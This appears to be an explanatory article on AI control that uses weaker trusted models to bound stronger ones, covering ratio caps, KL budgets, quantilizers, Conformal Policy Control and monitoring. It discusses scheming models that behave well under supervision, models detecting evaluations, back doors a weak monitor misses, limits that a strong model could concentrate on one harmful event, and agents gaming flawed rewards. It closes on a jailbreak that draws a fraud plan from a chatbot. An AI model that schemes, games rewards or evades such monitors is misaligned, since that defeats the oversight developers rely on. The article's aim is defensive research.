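# Using weaker trusted models to bound a stronger model's behavior

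## How a weaker model can limit a stronger one

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and writes by sampling from those probabilities. The most capable models now carry out long tasks as agents with little supervision, and their developers cannot reliably show in advance that they will behave as intended. One line of AI safety research uses a weaker model to limit what a stronger one can do, or to check what it has done. The weaker model is older, smaller or more narrowly trained, and the developer knows its behavior well enough to rely on it.

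The weaker, trusted model is the *anchor*, and the more capable, less trusted one is the *strong model*. Each is a *policy*, a rule giving the probability of each action or answer in each situation. The *capability gap* is how much better the strong model is than the anchor at the task. This gap is the reason to use the strong model, but a large gap also makes the anchor a poorer guide to whether the strong model's work is safe, because the best of that work may look very little like anything the anchor would produce.

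*I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (2026) describes a similar approach in avionics, an older branch of engineering, where engineers adopted complex hardware such as multiprocessors cautiously and put safety nets and checks around it. The paper raises the question of whether small or domain-specific models might likewise be "easier both to check and keep in check", but doesn't answer it, and the evidence is mixed.

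### Why a developer might trust the smaller model

"Trusted" has a narrow meaning in this literature. The forum post *untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* uses it for a model whose developer is sure it is not working against them because it is not capable of doing so. The concern is deceptive alignment, or scheming, in which a model behaves well under supervision so that it can pursue other aims later. Scheming requires strategic reasoning and knowledge of the model's own circumstances, such as when it is in training and who reads its output. A developer can test for both by training the model on relevant questions, which leaves it little room to hide what it knows, and then quizzing it on similar ones. A model that still fails is very unlikely to be scheming. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) relies on the same premise, that a model cannot scheme without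 the capabilities scheming requires.

Newer evidence supports the link between a model's general weakness and its inability to plan without writing the plan down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models which predict text better also reason better without writing the reasoning down. Some architecture changes have the same effect, so a low parameter count doesn't prove that a model can't plan this way. Readers of the forum post raised two further objections. A model trained by reinforcement learning might spread a plan over many steps of output, none of which needs much hidden reasoning. A model trained on human writing has also read many examples of deceit, which it could reproduce without being able to devise them itself.

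A small model may also be easier to test. A test is informative only if the model behaves the same way outside it, and a small model may be less able to recognize that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked twelve models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ran from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar et al., 2026) ran a similar test on 37 open models and found that those with two billion parameters or fewer scored close to chance.

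Size explains less of this than one might expect. In Nayan and colleagues' data, ten times the parameters added only about 0.07 to the score, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clear power law in model size for a signal in the models' internal activations, not for their answers. The two can diverge. Nayan and colleagues could still distinguish tests from real use by internal activations, with an AUROC above 0.98, after rewording had pushed the models' answers below chance. They did this part of the work mainly on models with one and four billion parameters. A small model's failure to identify a test is therefore some reassurance about its test results, but arguably not much.

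The third ground for trust is knowledge of the training data. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses an unusually clear case, a "safe" model that never had access to a particular copyrighted work. Such a model could reproduce the work only by accident, and in most settings the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the length of the text.

An anchor that is trusted in one respect may be unreliable in others. A small model gets facts wrong and gives bad advice, and a model that has never seen one novel may have memorized another. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) states that the developer needs to trust the policy only to avoid the "particular bad outcomes" at issue. Any limit built on an anchor therefore applies only to the outcomes the anchor is trusted to avoid.

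### The anchor as a distribution and as a judge

A developer can use an anchor as a *distribution* or as a *judge*. Used as a distribution, the anchor gives the probability that it would have written any text the strong model might write. The developer calculates this by running the text through the anchor and multiplying the probabilities of its successive pieces, which doesn't require judging the text's quality or safety. Used as a judge, the anchor reads the strong model's work and rates it, for example with a suspicion score, so its usefulness depends on how well it can recognize what is wrong.

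Suppose the strong model hides a back door in a program. An anchor too weak to devise the back door will give programs containing it very little probability, so it can be used to limit the strong model's distribution. If the same anchor is used as a judge, however, it may pass the code as harmless because it is too weak to spot the back door. Crude abuse is the opposite case, where the anchor may work better as a judge than as a limit on the distribution, since a small model might produce such abuse readily when prompted and still flag it reliably in someone else's text.

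The two approaches also provide different assurances. Limiting the strong model's output distribution gives inequalities that hold for any strong model, even a malicious one, as long as something enforces the limit. When the weaker model acts as a judge, the assurance comes from its record of how many bad cases it caught and how many harmless ones it flagged. That record may not carry over to a strong model that chooses outputs the judge is bad at evaluating.

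### Likelihood ratio, KL divergence and overlap

The inequalities require a measure of how far the strong model departs from the anchor. As an example, the probabilities below are for a question with three possible answers. They come from a toy example in *Integral Probability Boundaries* (Kulynych and Asoodeh, 2026), where they represent the shares of three groups in two populations.

| Answer | Anchor | Strong model | Likelihood ratio |
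|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The *likelihood ratio* of an answer is the probability the strong model gives it divided by the probability the anchor gives it. Answer C is four times as likely under the strong model, so its ratio is 4. Any one long text has a tiny probability under both models, so the ratio is more informative than either probability alone.

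*KL divergence* is the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the strong model's outputs. In the example it is 0.4 ln(0.57) + 0.2 ln(1) + 0.4 ln(4) ≈ −0.22 + 0 + 0.55 = 0.33 *nats*, the unit used with natural logarithms. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly.

*Overlap* is the probability mass the two models share. Adding the smaller probability from each row gives 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the total variation distance, which is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two models.

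### What a ratio cap guarantees

A *ratio cap* is an upper limit B on the likelihood ratio of every output. Write S(y) for the strong model's probability of output y and A(y) for the anchor's, and let E be any set of bad outputs. If S(y) ≤ B · A(y) for every y, then adding up over the outputs in E gives

S(E) ≤ B · A(E).

The bad event E is at most B times as likely under the capped strong model as under the anchor. Vyas and colleagues prove their main lemma this way. The developer does not have to list the outputs in E or be able to recognize them. If the anchor almost never produces them, a strong model under the cap rarely does.

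The guarantee is relative to the anchor's behavior in the same situation. Vyas and colleagues discuss a user who pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks for a copy. Even a model that never trained on the text will print it, so the cap lets the strong model print it too. They consider this the right result for copyright, because the user did the copying. It is less reassuring for dangerous requests, because if a request gets the anchor to comply, the cap lets the strong model comply too.

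A cap is suited to preventing outcomes that are rare under the anchor, so it also does little when the bad choice is likely under the anchor. The forum post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* gives the example of a doctor asking which of two drugs to give a patient. If the anchor assigns the two answers equal probability, a strong model that always names the wrong drug has a likelihood ratio of only 2 and a KL divergence of ln 2, about 0.7 nats. Almost any practical limit would allow that.

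The cap also limits good outcomes that are rare under the weaker model, because the proof applies to all outcomes, not only harmful ones. If the weaker model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a cap of 1,000 times its probability limits the strong model's success rate to one in a thousand. As the capability gap widens, more of the strong model's useful work becomes rare under the weaker model, and a developer who wants that work has to loosen the cap for everything else too.

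It is also hard to establish how rare the bad event is. If n independent trials of the anchor produce no bad outcome, the usual 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. Showing that the probability is at most one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a bad outcome, unless an argument from the training data can replace them. The trials also have to use the same version of the anchor that will be used in practice. Kulynych and Asoodeh bounded how far Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of compliance with harmful requests could shift when only the serving software changed. On one benchmark, the bounds stayed within five percentage points of the original rate, but they were much looser when the model's weights were stored at lower precision. A shift of five percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is 50,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million probability.

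### What a KL budget guarantees

A *KL budget* is a fixed upper limit on total KL divergence over an answer or episode. It is weaker than a ratio cap. A ratio cap of B keeps KL divergence at or below ln B (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026, *Conformal Policy Control*), because KL divergence is an average of log ratios and an average cannot exceed its largest term. But a KL budget of ln B does not guarantee that every ratio stays at or below B.

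Suppose the anchor gives a bad event probability q and the budget is K nats. The strong model's probability p for the event then has to satisfy

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ K.

The left side is the KL divergence that remains after sorting all outputs into two bins, the bad event and everything else. *ThinkSafe* (2026) proves the inequality by splitting the full KL divergence into this two-bin expression plus two nonnegative terms for how the models differ inside each bin. Both terms are zero when the strong model keeps the anchor's proportions within each bin and only moves probability from one bin to the other. A strong model therefore does the most harm its KL budget allows when it makes one bad event more likely and otherwise copies the anchor.

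*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), on training models in mathematics, applies the same inequality to a good event, a correct solution. Raising the probability of a correct solution from α under the reference model to η requires at least the corresponding KL divergence. A KL budget, like a cap, therefore limits useful behavior that is unlikely under the reference model as well as harmful behavior.

For rare events, a ratio cap of e¹⁰ (about 22,026) is much stricter than a budget of 10 nats. When the anchor gives an event one chance in a million, the cap allows a probability of up to about 2.2%, while the budget allows up to about 76%. The table shows the highest probability that each limit permits.

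| Limit on the strong model | Event at one in a million under the anchor | Event at one in a trillion under the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of e (about 2.7) | 2.7 in a million | 2.7 in a trillion |
| Ratio cap of e¹⁰ (about 22,026) | 2.2% | 2.2 in 100 million |
| KL budget of 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| KL budget of 10 nats | 76% | 39% |
| Overlap of at least 0.7 | 30% | 30% |

A KL budget behaves this way because it limits only the average log likelihood ratio, so the strong model can use the whole budget on one event. At p = 76%, the log likelihood ratio is about 13.5 on the bad event and about −1.4 on everything else, which gives a weighted average of 10. The likelihood ratio on the bad event is roughly 760,000, far more than the cap would have allowed.

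Making an event rarer under the anchor tightens the limit on p only logarithmically. The inequality implies that p is at most (K + ln 2)/ln(1/q), so making a one-in-a-million event a million times rarer only doubles the denominator. *Learning Communities in the Presence of Errors* (2015) proves a bound of the same shape for an unrelated problem about finding groups in networks. A commenter on *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* gave the example of being stabbed. If the safe model would do it once in a trillion times, the penalty for making the stabbing certain is only the logarithm of a trillion, which is under 28 nats. Spread over an answer of a thousand tokens (the word fragments in which these models write), that averages less than 0.03 nats per token, which would be hard to notice.

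Two policies with the same KL divergence can carry very different risks. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers from one model and keeps the one a scoring program ranks highest. Kulynych and Asoodeh show that, whatever the scoring program rewards, no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the original model, and an event of probability q rises to at most 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For N = 22,000, the KL divergence is at most about 9 nats, and the probability of a one-in-a-million event rises to at most 2.2%. A developer who knew only that the divergence was 9 nats could not rule out a probability of 70% for the same event. Pinsker's inequality, a common shortcut in such analyses, is even less informative here, because it limits the rise in an event's probability to the square root of half the KL divergence, which is more than 1 at 9 nats.

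A KL budget of K approaches the strength of a ratio cap under an extra assumption. Vyas and colleagues suppose that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio stays within a fraction ε of its average, except with some small probability δ. The strong model's probability of the bad event is then at most e^((1+ε)K) times the anchor's, plus δ. This assumes that the strong model has not concentrated its budget on a few outputs. That may be reasonable for a model with no particular aim, but for one that might be seeking the bad event, it assumes what needs to be shown.

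The limit in the last row of the table applies only to overlap, so it permits the same 30% however rare the event is under the anchor. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if a developer trains for as much reward as the equivalent limit on total variation distance allows, the only actions that become more likely than under the anchor are those that maximize the reward. This holds even if the anchor is perfectly trustworthy. When the reward is a flawed stand-in for what the developer wants, those actions may be the harmful ones.

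### Why the direction of the divergence matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. The divergence used so far, from the strong model to the anchor, is an average over the strong model's outputs. Averaging over the anchor's outputs instead, with the ratio inverted, gives a different number and a much weaker safeguard.

Suppose the anchor gives a bad event a probability of one in a million and the strong model gives it one in two. The divergence from strong model to anchor is about 6.2 nats, and the reverse divergence is about 0.69. If the anchor's probability falls to one in a trillion, the strong-to-anchor divergence rises to 13.1. If the event is impossible under the anchor, that divergence becomes infinite, so any finite budget rules the event out. The reverse divergence stays at about 0.69 in both cases because it averages over the anchor's outputs, which almost never include the bad event,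 so the event itself adds almost nothing to the average. Cohen and colleagues prefer the strong-to-anchor direction for this reason.

The measure in the reverse direction grows when the strong model stops doing things that the anchor does often. That makes it the natural measure for training an imitator, which should cover everything its demonstrator does. If the anchor is itself an imitation of trusted people, it will usually be close to them only in this direction, and a strong model that stays near the anchor can still end up far from the people.

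### Training, generation and review

During training, the anchor serves as the *reference policy*, against which the developer measures how far the strong model has departed. Developers usually limit this departure with a *KL penalty*, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows with the KL divergence between the two policies. The penalty doesn't cap the divergence, so a large enough reward can outweigh almost any departure. After training, the strong model runs alone, and nothing recomputes the divergence when it encounters a situation that training didn't cover.

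At *generation*, the anchor runs beside the strong model and restricts each output. Prinster and colleagues use a safe policy to regulate an untested one, sampling candidate outputs and rejecting some to keep the likelihood ratio under a threshold. *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* instead blends the two models' probabilities as far as a KL limit allows. Both methods apply the limit outside the strong model, so it does not depend on what that model learned in training. The developer must pay to run two models, which need to share the same set of possible outputs. The system also sometimes *abstains*, returning no answer because none passed the check. In a task with many steps, the ratios multiply, so the overall ratio can exceed the cap set on each step.

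*Review* happens after the strong model has written or proposed something. The anchor's natural role here is as a judge, or *monitor*, a model that reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags suspected misbehavior. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is now typical to have one frontier agent monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. A frontier monitor narrows the capability gap, but a developer who chooses one can no longer argue that the monitor is too weak to scheme.

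## Capping how far a new policy departs from a safe one

Under a ratio cap of 10, no bad event can be more than 10 times as likely as it is under the anchor. A developer still has to decide how large the cap should be and how to get the most useful work within it. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, published in 2016, makes the best use of a given cap. Conformal Policy Control, by Prinster and colleagues, chooses the cap from data.

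### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor developed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, to address the problem of a utility function that leaves out something its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system built to make money on the stock market, with a utility function that does not account for market crashes. If causing a crash is the most profitable action, a system that always takes the highest-scoring action will cause one.

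A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a human trader might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and samples from what remains in proportion to the trusted probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what the trader might do. With q = 1, it imitates the trader, and as q shrinks towards zero, it approaches the best action the trader would ever take.

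The guarantee follows from the sampling rule. Write Q(y) for the quantilizer's probability of action y and A(y), as before, for the anchor's. Discarding everything below the top fraction q and rescaling the rest to add up to 1 multiplies the surviving probabilities by 1/q. (An action that straddles the threshold keeps only part of its probability.) So for every action,

Q(y) ≤ A(y)/q.

This is a ratio cap of 1/q. Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative, including one the designers forgot to write down. Multiplying both sides by c(y) and adding up over all actions gives

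expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the anchor.

If the human trader's actions crash the market once in 100,000 times, a 0.1-quantilizer's actions crash it at most once in 10,000.

### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is optimal in a worst-case sense. Suppose the designers know that the anchor's hidden cost averages k per action, but not which actions carry it. If another rule for choosing actions has a largest likelihood ratio of t against the anchor, the worst case is that all of the hidden cost sits on the action where that ratio is reached. The anchor's average cost is still k, but the other rule takes the costly action t times as often, so its average cost is tk, and no lower cost can be guaranteed.

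For a given t, the policy that earns the most utility gives the highest-scoring action the maximum allowed probability, which is t times its probability under the anchor. It then does the same for the next highest-scoring action, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This covers the top 1/t of the anchor's distribution, so the policy is a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

The same argument shows a problem with some more familiar compromises, such as choosing the single action with the highest utility after subtracting a penalty for being unlikely under the anchor. The forum post *When to use quantilization* notes that this rule still tends to settle on one fixed action. If the anchor takes that action once in a billion times, the likelihood ratio is a billion, so the bound on the expected hidden cost is a billion times the anchor's expected cost. With a continuous range of actions, the ratio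 can be infinite, and the argument then gives no bound on the cost.

*Explained simply quantilizers* includes the view that this optimality theorem is the important part of Taylor's work, since keeping a policy near a safe one is already standard in training language models. It also describes best-of-N sampling from the anchor as an approximation that takes less compute. Its ratio cap is N, so its worst-case harm matches that of a quantilizer with q = 1/N, but its actions rank lower on average. The best of 10 draws is on average at the 91st percentile of the anchor's distribution, while a 0.1-quantilizer's action is on average at the 95th.

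### Where the guarantee runs out

The proof holds only if costs are never negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considered utility functions that also leave out benefits. Suppose half of the anchor's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so the anchor's hidden costs average zero. If the harmful half scores higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes only harmful actions and loses 1,000 every time. The cap doesn't prevent this because it only limits how much more often the system takes an action than the anchor does, and here the damage comes from dropping the beneficial actions that had offset the harm.

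Carey proved that the best strategy depends on which hidden effects are possible:

- If hidden benefits are limited and hidden harms are not, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee.
- If hidden harms are limited and benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the stated utility or copying the anchor.
- If neither is limited, only exact imitation of the anchor has any guarantee.

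*When to use quantilization* argues that fully general, autonomous tasks belong in the last group, because the actions involved can have large and complicated effects in both directions. That would confine quantilizers to narrower tasks.

Even where the guarantee holds, a quantilizer may not be worth using. Lowering q raises both the expected utility and the limit on hidden cost, which grows as k/q. The gain in utility justifies the higher limit only if some actions are fairly common under the anchor and also much better than its average.

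Carey's experiments were small and had mixed results. He used three simulated games in which the stated reward was a poor substitute for real performance:

- In a driving task, the reward was for being far to the right, and an agent trained on it stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line.
- In a walking task, the reward was for leaning forward, and the trained agent fell over.
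- In video pinball, the agent found that it could trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely.

The anchors were networks trained to imitate 901, 3,835 and 380 human games respectively. The quantilizers beat the reward-maximizing agents in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than plain imitation in the walking task, but quantilizers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Taylor's guarantee applied only in Pinball. Carey's quantilizers only approximated the ideal, because he trained each one on a limited sample of high-scoring games, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors in that training.

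Like any ratio cap, the quantilizer also limits good actions that the anchor rarely takes and rules out those that the anchor never takes.

### Capping a model that already exists

Prinster and colleagues assume that the developer has a safe policy, which serves as the anchor, and a new policy that has already been optimized by any method. The developer also has a *loss*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly an output breaks the rules. For a model that answers medical questions, the loss might be the share of claims that are false. The developer sets a *risk tolerance* α, the highest average loss they will accept, and the method finds a cap on how far the new policy can depart from the safe one while keeping the average loss at or below α.

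For a given cap B, the method takes the smaller of two numbers for each output: the new policy's probability S(y), and B times the anchor's probability A(y). It then divides by the total, written ψ, so that the results add up to 1:

capped probability of y = min(S(y), B · A(y)) / ψ.

Dividing by ψ loosens the cap. In the earlier question with three possible answers, the anchor gave them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the strong model gave them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. With B = 1.5, the cap limits the third answer to 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The other two stay at 0.4 and 0.2, so the total is 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 raises the third answer to 0.2, which is twice the anchor's probability, although the nominal cap was 1.5 times.

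In general, the limit on the likelihood ratio after renormalization is B/ψ. When the two models have a lot in common, ψ is close to 1, so B/ψ is close to B. At B = 1, ψ is the overlap between the models. If a strong model shares only a thousandth of its probability mass with the anchor, a nominal cap of 1 lets some outputs become 1,000 times as likely as under the anchor. A developer applying the inequality for ratio caps therefore needs to use B/ψ in place of B. The risk guarantee still holds because the method estimates risk for the renormalized policy.

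This cap differs from the "clipping" common in reinforcement learning. Algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) also compare the new policy's probabilities with an older policy's, and they stop rewarding changes once the ratio between them leaves a fixed interval. But they check only the outputs sampled during training. According to earlier work cited by *Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026), all the sampled ratios can stay inside the interval while KL divergence becomes arbitrarily large, or even infinite. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes the two methods, listing Conformal Policy Control as a way to control safety losses at deployment and PPO's clipping as part of the training objective.

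### Choosing the cap from the anchor's record

To choose B, the developer needs to estimate how risky each capped policy would be without running it, and can do this from the anchor's past outputs. If the capped policy is twice as likely as the anchor to give some answer, the loss recorded for that answer counts double. The average of the recorded losses, weighted by these likelihood ratios, estimates the capped policy's risk. The developer can compute the ratios exactly because both policies are known.

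The method adds one imaginary case to the record, to stand for the next output. It gives this case the worst possible loss, 1, and the largest weight that any output could have. The estimate is then

estimated risk = (sum of weight × loss over the record + largest weight) / (sum of weights + largest weight).

Suppose that only the third of the example's three answers breaks the rules, and that the record holds 100 of the anchor's answers in exactly the expected proportions, so 10 of them are violations.

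| Cap B | ψ | Real limit on the ratio (B/ψ) | True risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10.0% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 14.3% | 15.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 20.0% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 2.50 | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 40.0% | 42.3% |

The capped policy is identical to the anchor at B = 0.5 and to the strong model at B = 4. With a tolerance of 20%, the method would choose B = 1 from this list. A cap of 1.5 would actually barely meet the tolerance, but the imaginary case makes its estimate slightly too high.

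The method tries caps in order, from the most cautious to the most aggressive, and stops as soon as one fails. This avoids a selection error that can arise from the simpler approach of estimating the risk of every cap and taking the largest that passes. Risk does not always rise steadily with the cap, because loosening it may first let in outputs that break the rules and then make them rarer by letting in others that don't. With many caps to choose from, a risky one may also pass by luck, and a search for the largest would tend to find it. In a simulation with losses that rose and fell like this, Prinster and colleagues found that the standard method, which searches from the aggressive end, exceeded the risk tolerance, while searching from the cautious end stayed within it.

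### Sampling from the capped policy

A language model has too many possible outputs to compute ψ exactly. An estimate from samples is enough to choose the cap, and *rejection sampling* can produce outputs without using ψ. The method draws an output from the strong model, computes its likelihood ratio, and always accepts it if the ratio is below B. Otherwise, it accepts the output with probability B divided by the ratio. The accepted outputs follow the capped policy exactly. In the example with B = 1.5, the method always accepts the first two answers and accepts the third, whose ratio is 4, with probability 3/8.

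The share of accepted draws is ψ, so each answer takes 1/ψ draws on average, or 1.33 in the example. With an overlap of a thousandth and B = 1, it takes 1,000. Drawing from the anchor instead and accepting in proportion to the ratio takes B/ψ draws on average, which is fewer when B is below 1 and the same when B = 1. A wide capability gap therefore makes the method compute-intensive as well as restrictive, because a strong model that writes very differently from the anchor will have most of its outputs rejected.

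### The theorem and its stability term

The main theorem limits the capped policy's average loss to

α + max(α, 1 − α) × ε.

Here ε measures how unstable the choice of cap is, as the average relative change in the chosen cap when one case in the data is swapped for another. If swapping a case moves the cap by 1% on average and the tolerance is 20%, the guaranteed limit is 20% + 0.8 × 1% = 20.8%.

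The extra term is there because the cautious search isn't quite enough by itself. Prinster and colleagues give a three-case counterexample for a closely related method, in which the setting being tuned changes the loss directly. The same kind of search there leads to an average loss 1.5 times the tolerance. The guarantee has to assume that the loss changes smoothly with the setting, which a developer usually can't check. A ratio cap removes this problem because changing B by 1% changes the capped probability of any output by at most about 1%, whatever the environment is like.

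For small tolerances, however, the stability term can be larger than the tolerance. With α = 0.1% and the same 1% instability, the guaranteed limit is about 1.1%, eleven times what the developer asked for. In principle, the developer can compensate by aiming for a stricter tolerance. Prinster and colleagues work out such an adjustment for the related method and state that a similar one would apply here.

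The theorem also assumes exact weights. When the record comes from several rounds of changing policies, computing exact weights requires an infeasible sum over every possible ordering of the data. In practice, the method treats all earlier policies as one mixture and takes the largest weight found in a sample. A sample can miss an output with an unusually high weight, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the version used in the experiments.

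Several other conditions apply:

- The developer must be able to compute the probability that each policy gives to an output. This is easy for a language model whose weights the developer holds, and often impossible for one available only through another company's service.
- The mix of situations must stay the same. If users start asking different questions, the record no longer describes them, and the developer has to calibrate again.
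- Someone has to score the losses in the record. A plain ratio cap covers harms that nobody has thought of, but the choice of B here reflects only violations that somebody recognized.

The guarantee is also an average over situations. A policy that always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest would still meet a 1% tolerance. Prinster and colleagues consider an average appropriate for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about any particular case.

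### Results on sequence design and active learning

The most demanding test was a stand-in for designing biological molecules. The task was to find a sequence of 32 symbols, from an alphabet of 32, that contained four hidden patterns of four symbols each. Some sequences were infeasible, just as some proteins are impossible to produce. A genetic algorithm generated the first data from a single feasible sequence. Prinster and colleagues trained a language model with 14 million parameters on the improvements the algorithm found, which became the safe policy. In each later round, they sampled sequences, scored them, trained the model further on the results and capped the new version before sampling again.

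Without a cap, the share of infeasible sequences quickly rose above 80%. With a cap, the share followed the chosen tolerance, and the sequences still improved from round to round. Tolerances above 0.6 led to slightly better sequences than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible attempts. This result is useful for design work, where an infeasible sequence only wastes a test, but it is limited evidence about safety, because a tolerance of 0.6 allows six in ten outputs to be infeasible. The safe and optimized policies were also versions of the same very small model, so the gap between them was much smaller than the gap between a trusted model and a frontier one.

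A test on *active learning*, where a system chooses which data to learn from next, used a stricter tolerance of 0.2. The system selected records from three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use, and preferred those it was most uncertain about. The researchers added an artificial rule that was likely to forbid unusual records, which tend to be the uncertain ones. The cap kept violations at the target while prediction errors fell, and the capped system sometimes ended with lower errors than the uncapped one.

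Another comparison shows why stating a risk directly is useful in practice. On a two-dimensional optimization problem where the tolerated rate of rule-breaking was 0.4, a standard constrained optimization method exceeded that rate at all three settings tested. With a cap, the same method stayed well below 0.4 at every setting and earned a similar or better reward.

### Why the method cannot certify rare harms

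The imaginary worst case in the risk estimate puts a floor under it. Suppose a record of n cases contains no violations at all, and every case has equal weight, as happens when the capped policy is the same as the anchor. The estimate is then

1/(n + 1).

With 1,000 cases, the lowest risk the method can certify is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. No cap can meet a stricter tolerance, however good the anchor is. The method then falls back on the anchor, whose safety the developer has to assume. Certifying a risk of one in a million would take 999,999 cases without a violation.

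Any real departure from the anchor raises the floor on the estimated violation rate. The weights average about 1, but the largest can reach r, the actual limit on the ratio. If a record of n cases contains no violations, the estimate is roughly r/(n + r), which is about 9% for 1,000 cases and r = 100. The same formula gives the largest ratio a clean record allows at a given tolerance. With 1,000 cases, a tolerance of 1% allows a ratio of about 10, and a tolerance of 0.2% allows about 2.

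The method suits the uses it was built for, such as limiting false medical claims or impossible molecules, where violations are common enough to count. It doesn't cover catastrophes that must never happen more than once in a million outputs, or harms too severe to allow even one example in the record. For those, a developer has to fall back on the plain inequality for ratio caps and find some other reason to believe the harm is rare under the anchor.

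### Caps on separate steps multiply

So far each output has been a single choice. An agent makes many choices in a row, and a cap on each one limits the whole sequence much less than it appears to. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, studied this for control problems such as robotics, where an agent starts from a safe base policy and learns a new task.

The probability of a whole episode is a product. At each step, one factor is the policy's probability of choosing the action, and another is the environment's probability of responding as it did. Dividing the new policy's probability for an episode by the base policy's cancels the environment's factors, because the environment is the same in both. What remains is the product of the likelihood ratios at each step. If each is at most b, then over T steps

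probability of a violation under the new policy ≤ bᵀ × probability under the base policy.

The developer doesn't need a model of the environment to use this result, but the factor grows exponentially with the number of steps. If b = 1.1, each action can be at most 10% more likely than under the base policy, and over 100 steps the factor is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

| Steps in the episode | Total factor with a per-step cap of 1.1 | Per-step cap that keeps the total at 10 |
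|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 1.023 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 1.0023 |

Cloete and colleagues estimate the base policy's violation rate from test runs. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a violation give an upper bound of about 0.3% on that rate. With a per-step cap of 1.1, the bound on the new policy's rate passes 100% after 61 steps and no longer guarantees anything. They write that their bound will "always eventually explode" in long episodes, and they recommend it mainly for short ones.

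MIRI's announcement notes that Taylor's ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A 0.1-quantilizer can make an action up to 10 times as likely as it was under the anchor. These increases multiply across decisions, which would be enough to spoil the guarantee. If the quantilizer chooses afresh at each of ten decisions, it can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely.

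The factor bᵀ is a worst case, and how close a policy can come to it depends on the kind of harm. If one reckless action is enough to cause a disaster, and the base policy has the same small chance of taking it at every step, a cap of 1.1 lets the total risk rise by only about 10%, however long the episode. The risk can grow by a larger factor when harm builds up from many small choices. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions, each with a 50% chance of going wrong under the base policy, and disaster follows if at least 74 do. The chance of disaster is then about 0.8 in a million. If the new policy raises each decision's chance of going wrong to 55%, the most that the cap allows, the risk rises to about 70 in a million. Although the new policy is almost identical to the base policy at every step, the risk of disaster is 84 times higher, which is still far below the worst-case factor of 13,800.

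Unlike Conformal Policy Control, SPoRt replaces the new policy's distribution at each step with the nearest one, in KL divergence, that satisfies the cap. The result is already a proper probability distribution, so its ratio stays at most b without a renormalization step that could loosen the cap. Finding this distribution is practical because Cloete and colleagues assume that actions follow simple bell curves, but a language model's distribution over texts has no such form.

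Setting one cap for the whole output avoids the multiplication. Prinster and colleagues did this for their 32-symbol sequences, and filters on complete answers from a language model do the same. The system must then hold the output back until it is finished and checked. That works for a molecule or a written answer, but an agent that sends emails or changes files as it goes has already acted by the time anyone can compute the ratio for the whole episode.

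## Filtering answers with a small domain model

A cap on complete answers can work as a filter. The strong model writes freely, and the system checks the finished answer against the cap before anyone sees it. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) introduces VALID, a filter of this kind for chatbots that should discuss only one subject. In the paper's example, a health service's chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud, but offers a five-point plan when the user adds a string of odd characters to the request. Safety training makes a model refuse more often, but attackers keep finding new ways around it. Emde and colleagues wanted a guarantee that also covers prompts nobody has tried yet.

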